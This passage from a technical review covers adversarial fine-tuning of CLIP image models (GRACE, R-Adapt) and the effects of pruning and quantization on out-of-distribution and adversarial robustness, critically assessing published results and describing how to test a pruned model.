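LAAT uses text features as fixed targets, and PMG-AFT keeps the model's outputs close to those of the pretrained CLIP. PMG-AFT was the most accurate of the four earlier methods on ordinary ImageNet images, but its ID accuracy was still 17 points lower than that of plain fine-tuning.

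GRACE, Chopra and colleagues' own method, lost less than one point. Its reported average is also 2.9 points higher than PMG-AFT's, but that lead comes entirely from the unattacked ImageNet-A images. The two methods have the same adversarial accuracy, and GRACE's advantage is that its ID accuracy is 16 points higher.

GRACE has three parts. It trains only LoRA corrections of rank 64, which keeps the weights close to the pretrained ones. It then adds an attack on the weights themselves. At each step it searches for a small weight change $\Delta$, as well as an image change $\delta$, that raises the loss:

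$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon,\ \|\Delta\|\le\rho} L(f_{\theta+\Delta}(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Training against both favours weights whose neighbours also work well. The weight change has low rank, and layers where the loss curves most sharply get a higher rank, up to 4.

The last part compares three features of each image: unaltered, attacked, and attacked with perturbed weights. GRACE penalises the volume that these three unit-length vectors span, which is the square root of the determinant of their $3 \times 3$ table of dot products. The volume is 0.17 if every pair has a dot product of 0.9, and 0.71 if every pair has a dot product of 0.5. However, the volume is zero whenever the three vectors lie in one plane. For example, there is no penalty if the unaltered and weight-perturbed features coincide, even if the attacked feature points in a different direction. This term alone therefore cannot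 make a model robust.

The ablation results agree, as the table of average accuracies (in per cent) shows. The adversarial column again includes the unattacked images.

| Version | ID | OOD | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | 72.8 | 55.0 | 8.2 |
| LoRA with the volume penalty | 72.0 | 56.5 | 8.6 |
| LoRA with the weight attack, ranks not adjusted | 71.0 | 53.0 | 17.2 |
| LoRA with the weight attack, ranks adjusted | 72.5 | 54.0 | 22.2 |
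| GRACE, all parts | 74.2 | 57.0 | 22.4 |
| TeCoA with LoRA | 60.0 | 45.0 | 22.5 |
| PMG-AFT with learned prompts | 70.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |

Nearly all the adversarial accuracy comes from the weight attack, whose loss also includes the attacked images. The volume penalty mainly helps ID and OOD accuracy. Training fewer weights also helped the older methods. TeCoA gained more than seven points of ID accuracy with LoRA, and PMG-AFT with learned prompts came within about four points of GRACE. A fair estimate of GRACE's advantage over the best simple alternative is therefore about four points of ID accuracy, not sixteen.

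GRACE lost as much accuracy under natural shift as plain fine-tuning did. It scored 58.5% on ImageNet-R and 20.0% on ImageNet-A, compared with 68.8% and 32.7% for the untuned model.

All these figures come from the group that designed GRACE, which tested only with APGD-CE. The other three attacks in AutoAttack could lower the adversarial accuracies, possibly by different amounts for each method. A loss of less than one point of ID accuracy is unusual for adversarial training, so a team should repeat the test with the full suite before relying on this result.

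### R-Adapt and the first layers

Nie and colleagues studied where in the network adversarial training creates robustness. Starting at the input, they replaced the parts of a standard CLIP encoder one by one with those of the adversarially trained FARE model and attacked each hybrid. On Caltech-256, replacing only the layer that turns image patches into features raised adversarial accuracy from 0% to 55.0%, and also replacing the attention part of the first block raised it to 80.7%. Replacing the remaining layers added little. On flower images, which FARE had not trained on, replacing the deeper layers lowered both ordinary and adversarial accuracy.

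The patch layer had become less sensitive to fine detail, where much of an attack's noise lies. The first attention block had almost stopped responding to the image. Its output for a plain white picture had a similarity of 0.95 to its outputs for 500 random images, compared with 0.37 in the standard model.

R-Adapt imitates both changes and leaves CLIP's weights frozen. A Gaussian filter weakens fine detail in the image before it enters the network. In the first block, a fixed set of numbers $A$, called the anchor, replaces or dilutes the attention output $h$:

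$$\hat h = \alpha A + \beta h$$

With $\alpha = 1.2$ and $\beta = 0$, the attention output is the same for every image. The network still receives the image because each transformer block adds its attention output to its input features. The anchor can come from passing a white image through the standard CLIP or a robust model. A version called R-Adapt⁺ instead learns the anchor by training on attacked copies of 2,000 ImageNet images.

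The table gives mean accuracy over 16 data sets, in per cent, with attacks at 4/255.

| Model | No attack | PGD | APGD-CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 69.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 49.6 | 48.4 | 48.2 |
| FARE | 56.2 | 53.7 | 52.8 |
| R-Adapt, anchor from standard CLIP | 66.2 | 39.2 | 48.4 |
| R-Adapt, anchor from FARE | 64.5 | 53.8 | 55.6 |
| R-Adapt⁺ | 67.0 | 53.5 | 57.2 |

R-Adapt⁺ loses less than three points of ordinary accuracy, while FARE loses almost fourteen. The adversarial figures are less convincing because Nie and colleagues' main measure of robustness is APGD-CE, which they label AutoAttack, and ordinary PGD lowered the accuracy of every version of R-Adapt more than APGD-CE did. True adversarial accuracy is at most the lower of the two figures, and using the lower figure for each model reduces the lead of R-Adapt⁺ over FARE from 4.4 points to less than one.

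Other results also suggest that the attacks were too weak. Under FAB, FARE's accuracy was 54.8% and R-Adapt⁺'s was 62.4% at both 2/255 and 4/255, although doubling the budget should make an attack more successful. FARE lost only 3.4 points under APGD-CE in these tests, but fell from 47.4% to 13.9% on ImageNet in Chopra and colleagues' tests. The data sets differ, and Nie and colleagues apparently used a larger CLIP, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

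The filter alone raised adversarial accuracy on Caltech-256 from 0% to 57.5%, a surprising gain for a mild blur. It weakens fine detail but leaves broad patterns almost unchanged, so an attacker who knows about it can put the adversarial changes in those patterns. A proper test computes the attack's gradients through both the filter and the anchor. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point that defences applied while a model is in use remain open to attacks designed around them. R-Adapt takes little enough compute to be worth trying, but a team should not trust its robustness until it has withstood such an attack.

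### Running the test and deciding whether to train

The team should attack the whole deployed system, including its class prompts and any filter. It should start with PGD at several budgets, such as 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 32/255. Adversarial accuracy should fall at each step and reach zero at the largest. If it levels off above zero, or if a gradient-free attack such as Square lowers it more than PGD does, PGD is failing and the measured accuracy is too high.

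Full AutoAttack is slow, so a team may have to run it on a sample of images. With 1,000 images and an adversarial accuracy of 25%, the standard error is about 1.4 points, small enough to detect the gap between FARE and TeCoA but not the one between PMG-AFT and GRACE.

Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on the share of pictures attackers will alter. If every mistake counts the same, the ImageNet figures imply that TeCoA is better than plain fine-tuning only when attackers have altered more than 48% of the pictures, and PMG-AFT only above 38%. For GRACE the threshold is 2.5%, provided its results hold up. If a missed attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake, adversarial training is worthwhile at a much lower share.

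## Pruning a fine-tuned model

Pruning removes weights from a fine-tuned model, which may otherwise be too large or too slow for the device it has to run on. The fraction of weights removed is the sparsity, and the model before pruning is the dense model. ID accuracy often holds up when half the weights or more are removed, but accuracy on shifted or attacked images can start to fall at lower sparsity.

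Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero. The network keeps its shape, so it runs faster only on software or hardware that can skip the zeros. Structured pruning removes whole channels or layers, which leaves a smaller network that runs faster without special support.

### What each criterion scores

A pruning criterion gives every weight a score and removes the weights with the lowest scores. The common ones need different information:

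- **Magnitude** scores a weight $w$ by its size, $|w|$, and needs no images.
- **LAMP** (layer-adaptive magnitude pruning) divides $w^2$ by the sum of squares of all weights in the same layer that are at least as large as $w$. The largest weight in each layer scores 1, so a layer whose weights are all small is not wiped out.
- **Taylor** uses the gradient $g$ of the loss. Changing a weight from $w$ to zero changes the loss by about $-gw$, so the score is $|gw|$.
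- **Wanda**, designed for language models, multiplies $|w|$ by the norm of the input that the weight receives on a sample of data. It usually ranks the weights that feed each output separately.
- **Movement** adds up $-g_t w_t$ over the steps $t$ of fine-tuning. Plain gradient descent changes a weight by $-\eta g_t$ per step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so with small steps the sum is close to $(w_{\mathrm{end}}^2 - w_{\mathrm{start}}^2)/2\eta$. Weights that grew score high, and weights that shrank score low.
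- **Gradient-sign agreement** needs labelled images from several sources, or domains. With $K$ domains and gradient $g_k$ in domain $k$, the score is

$$A(w) = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{m<n}\mathrm{sign}(g_m)\,\mathrm{sign}(g_n)$$

It is 1 when every domain pushes the weight in the same direction, and lower when they disagree.

Six made-up weights in two layers show how far these criteria can differ.

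| Weight | Layer | Size now | Size before fine-tuning | Size of gradient | Input norm | Gradient signs in three domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 1 | + + + |
| b | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 2 | + − + |
| c | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | − − − |
| d | 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | + + + |
| e | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | − + − |
| f | 2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 8 | − − − |

The next table gives the scores, with all six weights ranked together and the two lowest pruned. The movement row leaves out the factor $1/\eta$, which is the same for every weight.

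| Criterion | a | b | c | d | e | f | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | e, f |
| LAMP | 1 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.07 | c, f |
| Taylor | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | a, b |
| Wanda | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | c, d |
| Movement | −0.095 | 0.045 | 0.035 | −0.080 | 0.015 | 0.005 | a, d |
| Sign agreement | 1 | −0.33 | 1 | 1 | −0.33 | 1 | b, e |

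Each criterion removes a different pair of weights. Taylor removes the two largest because small changes in them barely affect the loss. But its estimate is reliable only for small changes, and setting a weight of 0.9 to zero is a large one. Most gradients are close to zero after fine-tuning has converged, so the Taylor score can be a poor guide for pruning a finished model unless retraining follows.

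### One step or several rounds

One-shot pruning removes all the chosen weights at once, while iterative pruning removes some, retrains the rest and repeats. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, ten rounds leave $0.8^{10}$, or 10.7%, of the original weights. With a full retraining in each round, the process takes eleven times the compute of the original training.

*A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) sorts six pruning methods into three families. The traditional methods are fine-tuning, which prunes a trained network once and then trains it further, and gradual magnitude pruning, which removes weights during training. The rewinding methods prune in rounds. Weight rewinding resets the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retrains them, while learning-rate rewinding keeps the trained weights and repeats only the learning-rate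 schedule. Both choose which weights to remove by magnitude, so they would also remove e and f first from the made-up weights.

The rewinding methods come from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that could reach the same accuracy if trained alone. Edgepopup and biprop, from the third family, extend this idea by searching a randomly initialised network for a subnetwork that already classifies well, without ever training its weights. Biprop also reduces each weight to one of two values.

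The closest equivalent of weight rewinding for a fine-tuned CLIP model would be to reset the remaining weights to their pretrained values and fine-tune again. Edgepopup and biprop, as tested, start from random weights, so they would discard the pretraining that made the model useful.

Retraining the pruned model on the ID images fine-tunes it further. In a CLIP model, further fine-tuning can lower OOD accuracy with or without pruning, so a fair comparison has to give the dense model the same extra training.

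### Networks trained from scratch on small images

Diffenderfer and colleagues trained five VGG- and ResNet-style networks on CIFAR-10, pruned them with all six methods to five sparsity levels between 50% and 95%, and repeated each combination five times. They tested the pruned networks on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C.

The traditional methods lowered accuracy on corrupted images, especially at high sparsity. The rewinding methods raised accuracy moderately on both clean and corrupted images. Edgepopup and biprop gave the largest gains on corrupted images, even where their clean accuracy was slightly below that of the dense network. At high sparsity, these gains were larger for networks that had more weights before pruning.

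One of their best single models was a wide ResNet-18 pruned to 96% sparsity with learning-rate rewinding and trained with AugMix, which mixes several random alterations of each image. It reached 91.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, more than two points above a dense ResNeXt-29 trained with the same augmentation. Because the two models also differ in architecture and width, the earlier comparison, which used each network as its own baseline, is better evidence of the effect of pruning.

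The robustness gains from pruning vary with the type of corruption. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues pruned three CIFAR-10 architectures with the same six methods to the same sparsity levels. Edgepopup and biprop made networks more robust to high-frequency corruptions such as random noise. CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of photographs, differs from CIFAR-10 mostly in the low frequencies, where OOD accuracy mostly follows ID accuracy. A robustness gain on noisy images is therefore little reason to expect one on photographs from a new source.

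In *Lost in Pruning* (2021), Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues asked instead how much of a network can go before accuracy drops. They call this the prune potential. If $f$ is the dense network and $f_s$ the network at sparsity $s$, the potential on a given test set is

$$P = \max\{\,s : \mathrm{acc}(f_s) \ge \mathrm{acc}(f) - \delta\,\}$$

with a small tolerance $\delta$, such as 0.5 points. The potential on clean test images was high, but it varied a great deal between test sets, and for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 small amounts of random noise in the images could reduce it significantly. A pruned network can therefore match the dense one on the usual test set and be less accurate on noisy or otherwise shifted images.

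The pruned networks kept most of their dense parents' behaviour but still became less accurate under shift. For each of 2,000 test images, Liebenwein and colleagues found the tenth of the pixels that mattered most to each network's decision, then showed those pixels to the other networks. By this test and one with random noise, a pruned network resembled its own dense parent more than a separately trained dense network did.

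Liebenwein et al. and Diffenderfer et al. disagree about whether pruning harms robustness, and their pruning methods don't fully explain the disagreement. Liebenwein et al. retrained after each round of pruning with the original learning-rate schedule. This method, called learning-rate rewinding, is one of those that raised accuracy on corrupted images in Diffenderfer et al.'s *A Winning Hand*. Diffenderfer et al. suspect that earlier studies used unsuitable methods or networks with too few spare weights. A lack of spare weights could explain the results for a network as small as ResNet-20, but Liebenwein et al. report the same pattern for several architectures, including a wide ResNet.

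They advise leaving the model unpruned if unexpected shifts may occur in use, pruning moderately if the team knows some of the shifts in advance, and pruning fully only if the team can account for all of them during training and pruning. They also recommend data augmentation during retraining, since robust training recovered some of what was lost to pruning. Few teams could prune at all if they followed this advice strictly, because unexpected shifts can occur in almost any deployment. A looser rule is to prune only as much as the model tolerates on every relevant shifted dataset.

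Neither study tested a pretrained model. Liebenwein and colleagues included ImageNet networks, but they trained these from random weights too. A CLIP model's OOD accuracy comes largely from pretraining, and pruning could damage it in ways that experiments on CIFAR-10 networks cannot show.

### When retraining matters more than the criterion

The criteria removed very different weights in the made-up example, but the choice of criterion can matter little after retraining. In *Adaptive Pruning with Module Robustness Sensitivity*, Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) pruned channels from a ResNet and a VGG network, removing about 53% of the ResNet's computation and 58% of the VGG network's. They then retrained the networks with TRADES and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

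| Criterion | ResNet, clean | ResNet, AutoAttack | VGG, clean | VGG, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 83.58 | 48.78 | 84.52 | 55.39 |
| Taylor | 83.23 | 48.76 | 84.85 | 53.35 |
| LAMP | 85.17 | 47.96 | 84.47 | 53.24 |

Under AutoAttack, the pruning criteria were within a point of each other on the ResNet and about two points apart on VGG. On clean images, they were about two points apart on the ResNet and less than half a point apart on VGG. The method of adversarial training made a much larger difference to AutoAttack accuracy. On a ResNet with about 74% of its computation removed, AutoAttack accuracy was 52.0% after TRADES and 30.5% after adversarial training with PGD alone. The PGD version was more accurate on clean images (85.8% against 83.2%).

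The gap between criteria may also be small because Bai and colleagues use the criterion only to choose channels within a layer, after deciding how much to remove from each layer. To set these amounts, they change one layer's weights within a limit to raise the adversarial loss, record the increase as the layer's sensitivity $m_i$, and prune in proportion to $1/m_i$. If two layers have sensitivities of 0.1 and 0.4, their shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so a target of 50% means removing 80% of the first layer's channels and 20% of the second's. (The printed formula gives 40% and 10% because it lacks a factor equal to the number of layers.) LAMP ranks weights within a layer in the same order as magnitude and differs mainly in how much it removes from each layer. With those amounts fixed, the two criteria should remove much the same channels, and some of the difference between their rows is probably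 training noise.

A separate comparison on CIFAR-10 also included random pruning and a criterion based on second derivatives of the loss. Models pruned with the five criteria again had similar accuracy after retraining, and accuracy fell as sparsity increased for all five.

On Tiny-ImageNet, which has small images in 200 classes, Bai and colleagues pruned about 75% of a ResNet-50's computation. After ordinary retraining, accuracy under PGD attack was 7.5% with Taylor pruning and 8.1% with magnitude pruning. Adding adversarial images to the retraining raised it to 21.3% for both methods and hardly changed clean accuracy. Using sensitivity to decide how much to prune from each layer raised accuracy under PGD further, to 25.3% and 23.9% respectively.

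The dense ResNet-50 had only 9.3% accuracy under PGD because it had no adversarial training. The results therefore show what adversarial training adds to a pruned network, but not how much pruning reduces robustness. Measuring that would require a dense network with the same adversarial training, which the comparison does not include. A team that has already made its model robust should keep that version as the baseline.

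### Domain-aware pruning of a fine-tuned ResNet

Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, study a case closer to that of someone with a fine-tuned model. They take a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tune it on all but one domain of a DomainBed dataset, prune it, and test it on the remaining domain.

Their method, DAP, keeps the fine-tuned weights frozen and trains one number $\lambda$ for each of them. The probability of keeping a weight is $1/(1+e^{-\lambda'})$, with

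$$\lambda' = \lambda + \alpha A(w)$$

where $A(w)$ is a running average of the sign agreement defined above and $\alpha$ sets its influence. Suppose that $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 2$. If all three domains agree, $\lambda'$ is 2.5 and the weight stays with a probability of 92%. If one disagrees, $\lambda'$ is −0.17 and the probability falls to 46%. At the end of training, the method removes every weight with a probability below one half. A penalty pushes the total towards the target sparsity.

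The paper reports that the pruned models exceed the dense model's OOD accuracy at 40% sparsity and keep more than 98% of it at 80% sparsity. The table lists accuracy on unseen domains, in per cent, and shows whether the figures support each claim. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, VLCS combines four photograph collections, and OfficeHome shows everyday objects in four styles. The last column gives the prune potential with a tolerance of 0.5 points, based on the four sparsity levels tested (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%).

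| Collection | Dense | 40% sparse | 80% sparse | Share of dense accuracy kept at 80% | Prune potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 100% | 80% |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 94% | 20% |
| OfficeHome | 67.7 | 69.9 | 62.3 | 92% | 40% |
| TerraIncognita | 54.2 | 51.1 | 46.4 | 86% | none |
| DomainNet | 43.6 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 100% | 80% |
| Mean | 65.7 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 95% | |

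At 40% sparsity the mean gain is 0.2 points, with gains of about two points on PACS and OfficeHome and a loss of three on TerraIncognita. The 98% claim holds only on PACS and DomainNet. DomainNet's potential is also less certain, because the model is within the tolerance at 80% sparsity but not at 60%.

On TerraIncognita, the wildlife-camera dataset, pruning lowered accuracy at every sparsity level. The paper says the 20% version beat every dense model there, but it scored 53.2%, below the 54.2% of its own dense model. The table's other dense results come from an earlier benchmark and are all between 46% and 51%, so the pruned model's lead over them is due more to the strong starting model than to pruning.

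The sparsity level is also hard to choose, because accuracy on the training domains stayed nearly perfect as weights were removed and so gave little warning of losses on other domains. When Sazdar and colleagues chose the checkpoint by validation accuracy on the training domains, the chosen models had an average sparsity of between 63% and 79%, depending on the collection. Their mean accuracy on unseen domains was 63.2%, 2.6 points below the dense model. A team therefore needs images from a shifted source to find the right level and benefit from the gain at 40% sparsity.

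On PACS at 80% sparsity, accuracy was 86.0% with DAP, 46.9% with magnitude pruning and 16.5% with Taylor pruning. This comparison favors DAP, which trained its masks for 100,000 steps, while the other two models had no training after pruning. Training the masks fits the network to the data even though the weights stay fixed, and it uses one trainable parameter for each weight that could be pruned. Bai and colleagues' results suggest that retraining the baselines would have closed much of the gap. At 40% sparsity, magnitude pruning lost only 0.1 points on PACS and 0.7 on OfficeHome, even without retraining.

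Sazdar and colleagues also ran DAP without the sign-agreement term. The two versions performed almost the same at low sparsity, and the full version did better only as sparsity rose. The gains at moderate sparsity therefore seem to come from learning the mask rather than from agreement between domains. Agreement matters more at higher sparsity, where the method has to choose among weights that all look useful and mean OOD accuracy is below that of the dense model.

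Their pruned networks also resisted attacks better than the dense ones. On PACS under PGD at 2/255, pruning to 80% sparsity raised accuracy from 35.5% to 69.3% on the training domains and from 24.4% to 46.2% on the unseen domain. This is a surprisingly large gain for a network with no adversarial training. Accuracy fell towards zero as the attack budget grew, as it should, and at 8/255 the sparse network was no better than the dense one on the unseen domain. But the attacks all relied on gradients and used at most ten steps. Long mask training might have made the network more confident, which can weaken such attacks. Testing with AutoAttack would show how much of the gain is real.

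### Removing layers from pretrained transformers

A transformer adds each layer's output to its input, so a layer that changes its input very little can be deleted with little effect on the layers after it. Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, score each layer by one minus the cosine similarity between its input and its output, averaged over 512 unlabelled images from a subset of ImageNet. They then remove the lowest-scoring layers, either whole blocks or separate attention and feed-forward parts.

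They first tested the pruned models on ImageNet with no retraining. The response depended heavily on the network:

- ViT-Base, with 12 blocks, lost 7 points of accuracy when one block was missing and fell to 3.3% without four.
- DeiT-Base has the same architecture and a different training recipe, and tolerated about twice as many removals.
- DINOv2-Giant, with 40 blocks and training without labels on 142 million images, kept 98.4% of its accuracy without ten of them. Removing eight made it 1.24 times as fast and reduced energy per image by about 20%.

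ViT-Base and DeiT-Base have the same architecture but differ in how much can be pruned from them. A team therefore cannot use a published result for another model with the same architecture to decide how many layers are safe to remove.

Viespoli and Nanni then froze the pruned networks, trained a new final layer for each of 12 other tasks, and compared them with the full networks. The tasks included classifying images of plankton, tree bark and the larynx, so the layers to remove had been chosen using images from a different task. This worked well for DINOv2. With eight blocks removed, its median change in accuracy was close to zero (90% confidence interval −0.9 to +0.6 points). ViT-Base also did much better with a new final layer than without one, but removing all 12 attention parts or all 12 blocks still left it clearly worse than the full network. DINOv3-Large lost accuracy in every configuration,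 with median losses from 2.8 to 56.9 points. Viespoli and Nanni suspect that it has little spare capacity because a much larger network was compressed into it, but they tested only one such model.

They also compared using the similarity score to choose which layers to remove with removing the same number at random, on five of the tasks. On ViT-Base and SwinV2, a transformer that processes images in stages, the similarity score gave better results in 23 of 24 comparisons, and random removal scored 7 to 13 points below the full model. On DINOv2 the difference was not statistically significant, apparently because nearly every layer changes its input only slightly. How well a criterion works therefore depends on the network as well as on the retraining.

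Two of the 12 tasks contain a real distribution shift. One tests a satellite-image classifier on regions absent from its training set, and the other trains on plankton pictures from one instrument and tests on pictures from another. On both, most pruned versions of DINOv2 and SwinV2 beat the full models, which suggests that removing layers did not especially hurt performance under shift.

The training set-up limits what one can conclude from this. The final layers trained for only five epochs, which was sometimes too short. On a set of 300 tissue images, the full DINOv2 model predicted the same class for every image and scored 41.7%, while a version without eight feed-forward parts scored 85.0%. Pruning seems to have helped there by making the final layer, which had trained badly on the full model, easier to train. Viespoli and Nanni also kept the encoders frozen on all 12 tasks, and a model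 with a fine-tuned encoder may respond differently to pruning.

### How the evidence divides

Most experiments on pruning and robustness used networks that never had any pretraining to lose. The table sorts the studies by what they pruned.

| Study | Starting network | Training after pruning | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffenderfer and colleagues | from scratch on CIFAR-10 | depends on the method | traditional pruning hurts on corrupted images, lottery-style pruning helps |
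| Fridovich-Keil and colleagues | from scratch on CIFAR-10 | depends on the method | gains depend on the corruption's frequency |
| Liebenwein and colleagues | from scratch, mainly CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | full schedule in each round | networks tolerate less pruning under shift |
| Bai and colleagues | trained on small images | adversarial | criterion changes AutoAttack accuracy by about two points at most |
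| Sazdar and colleagues | pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned | masks only | mean OOD accuracy unchanged at 40% sparsity, 3.5 points lower at 80% |
| Viespoli and Nanni | pretrained transformers, frozen | new final layer only | depends on the network, from no loss to collapse |

In two of the six studies, a network's encoder had been both pretrained and fine-tuned before pruning. Sazdar and colleagues pruned a ResNet-50, and Viespoli and Nanni pruned a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on the standard ImageNet. Both networks had supervised pretraining, and none of the six studies pruned a CLIP model. Lottery-style pruning therefore plausibly improves the robustness of small networks to corrupted images, but this has not been tested for the models used in most work on robust fine-tuning.

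### CLIP's feature directions and lower precision

Other work on CLIP gives some indirect evidence. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) studied the features of 12 robust image–text models in *Robust multimodal models have outlier features and encode more concepts*. A few features had far larger values than the rest, which made some directions in the feature space much more important than others. Removing the least important directions, up to 80% of the total, did not reduce accuracy or robustness.

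This result does not mean a team can delete 80% of CLIP's weights, because removing a direction (a weighted combination of features) from the encoder's output leaves nearly all the weights in place. It does suggest that if robustness depends on a small set of directions, pruning could reduce robustness a lot even at low sparsity by damaging those directions, while a criterion that spares them might preserve most of the robustness even at high sparsity. Fine-tuning also changes the features, so a team would have to measure the important directions again on its own model.

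Quantization, the other common way to shrink a model, stores each weight with fewer bits, usually by rounding it to the nearest of a fixed set of values. For weights between −1 and 1, 8 bits allow 256 values about 0.008 apart, and 4 bits allow 16 values about 0.13 apart. At 4 bits, a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.33. Quantization changes almost every weight slightly, whereas pruning sets some weights to zero.

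*Can Less Precise Be More Reliable?* (2025) found that quantizing CLIP models improved calibration in those that had been underconfident and often worsened it in those that had been overconfident. The pretraining data largely determined whether a model was underconfident or overconfident. A team that relies on confidence thresholds therefore has to recheck them after quantizing, even if accuracy is the same.

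Quantization and pruning can be combined. Viespoli and Nanni report that using both makes DINOv2's weights up to 16 times smaller. If the original weights use 32 bits, storing them in 4 bits makes them eight times smaller, and removing layers has to provide the remaining factor of two.

### Testing a pruned model

Pruning should come after fine-tuning, weight averaging and any adversarial training. Averaging a pruned model with its dense starting model would make the pruned weights nonzero again.

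The team needs to compare the pruned model with three others. The original dense model shows the total change. The dense model after the same extra retraining separates the effect of the missing weights from the effect of more fine-tuning. A model with the same amount removed at random from each layer, also retrained, shows whether the pruning criterion helps. If the randomly pruned model does as well, the team can use the criterion that takes the least compute and focus on retraining.

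The team then prunes the model to several levels, such as 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and measures accuracy separately on the ID validation images and each shifted validation set. These accuracies give the prune potential of each set. The level to choose is the lowest potential among the shifts the team expects, since an average would have hidden the losses on TerraIncognita. If a higher level passes and a lower one fails, as on DomainNet, the lower limit is safer.

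A loss of accuracy from pruning is easy to miss on a small test set. Suppose a pruned model corrects 15 of the dense model's errors on 500 images and makes 19 new ones. Accuracy falls by 0.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a 90% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to +1.1. The change is not statistically significant, but the true loss could still be more than two points. With 300 corrections and 380 new errors on 10,000 images, accuracy again falls by 0.8 points, but the interval runs from −1.2 to −0.4. This loss is statistically significant, and the interval excludes losses larger than about 1.2 points.

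The useful check is therefore whether the team would accept the loss at the lower end of the interval. Viespoli and Nanni set their limit at two points before running the analysis. DINOv2 without 12 blocks did not differ significantly from the full model, but its interval reached down to −3.6 points, so they did not count the two as equivalent.

If attacks are a concern, the team should repeat its adversarial tests on both the dense and the pruned model. The comparison is only informative if the dense model has had adversarial training, because otherwise it has almost no adversarial accuracy for pruning to reduce.

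The team should also compare per-class accuracy and calibration, since a rare class can lose most of its accuracy while overall accuracy barely changes. It should measure speed on the target device, because a model with 80% unstructured sparsity may run no faster than the dense one. In that case, pruning has lowered accuracy and the only benefit is a smaller file. If the model will run in 8 or 4 bits, the team should repeat these checks on the quantized version and run the final test on shifted data with the exact file it plans to deploy.
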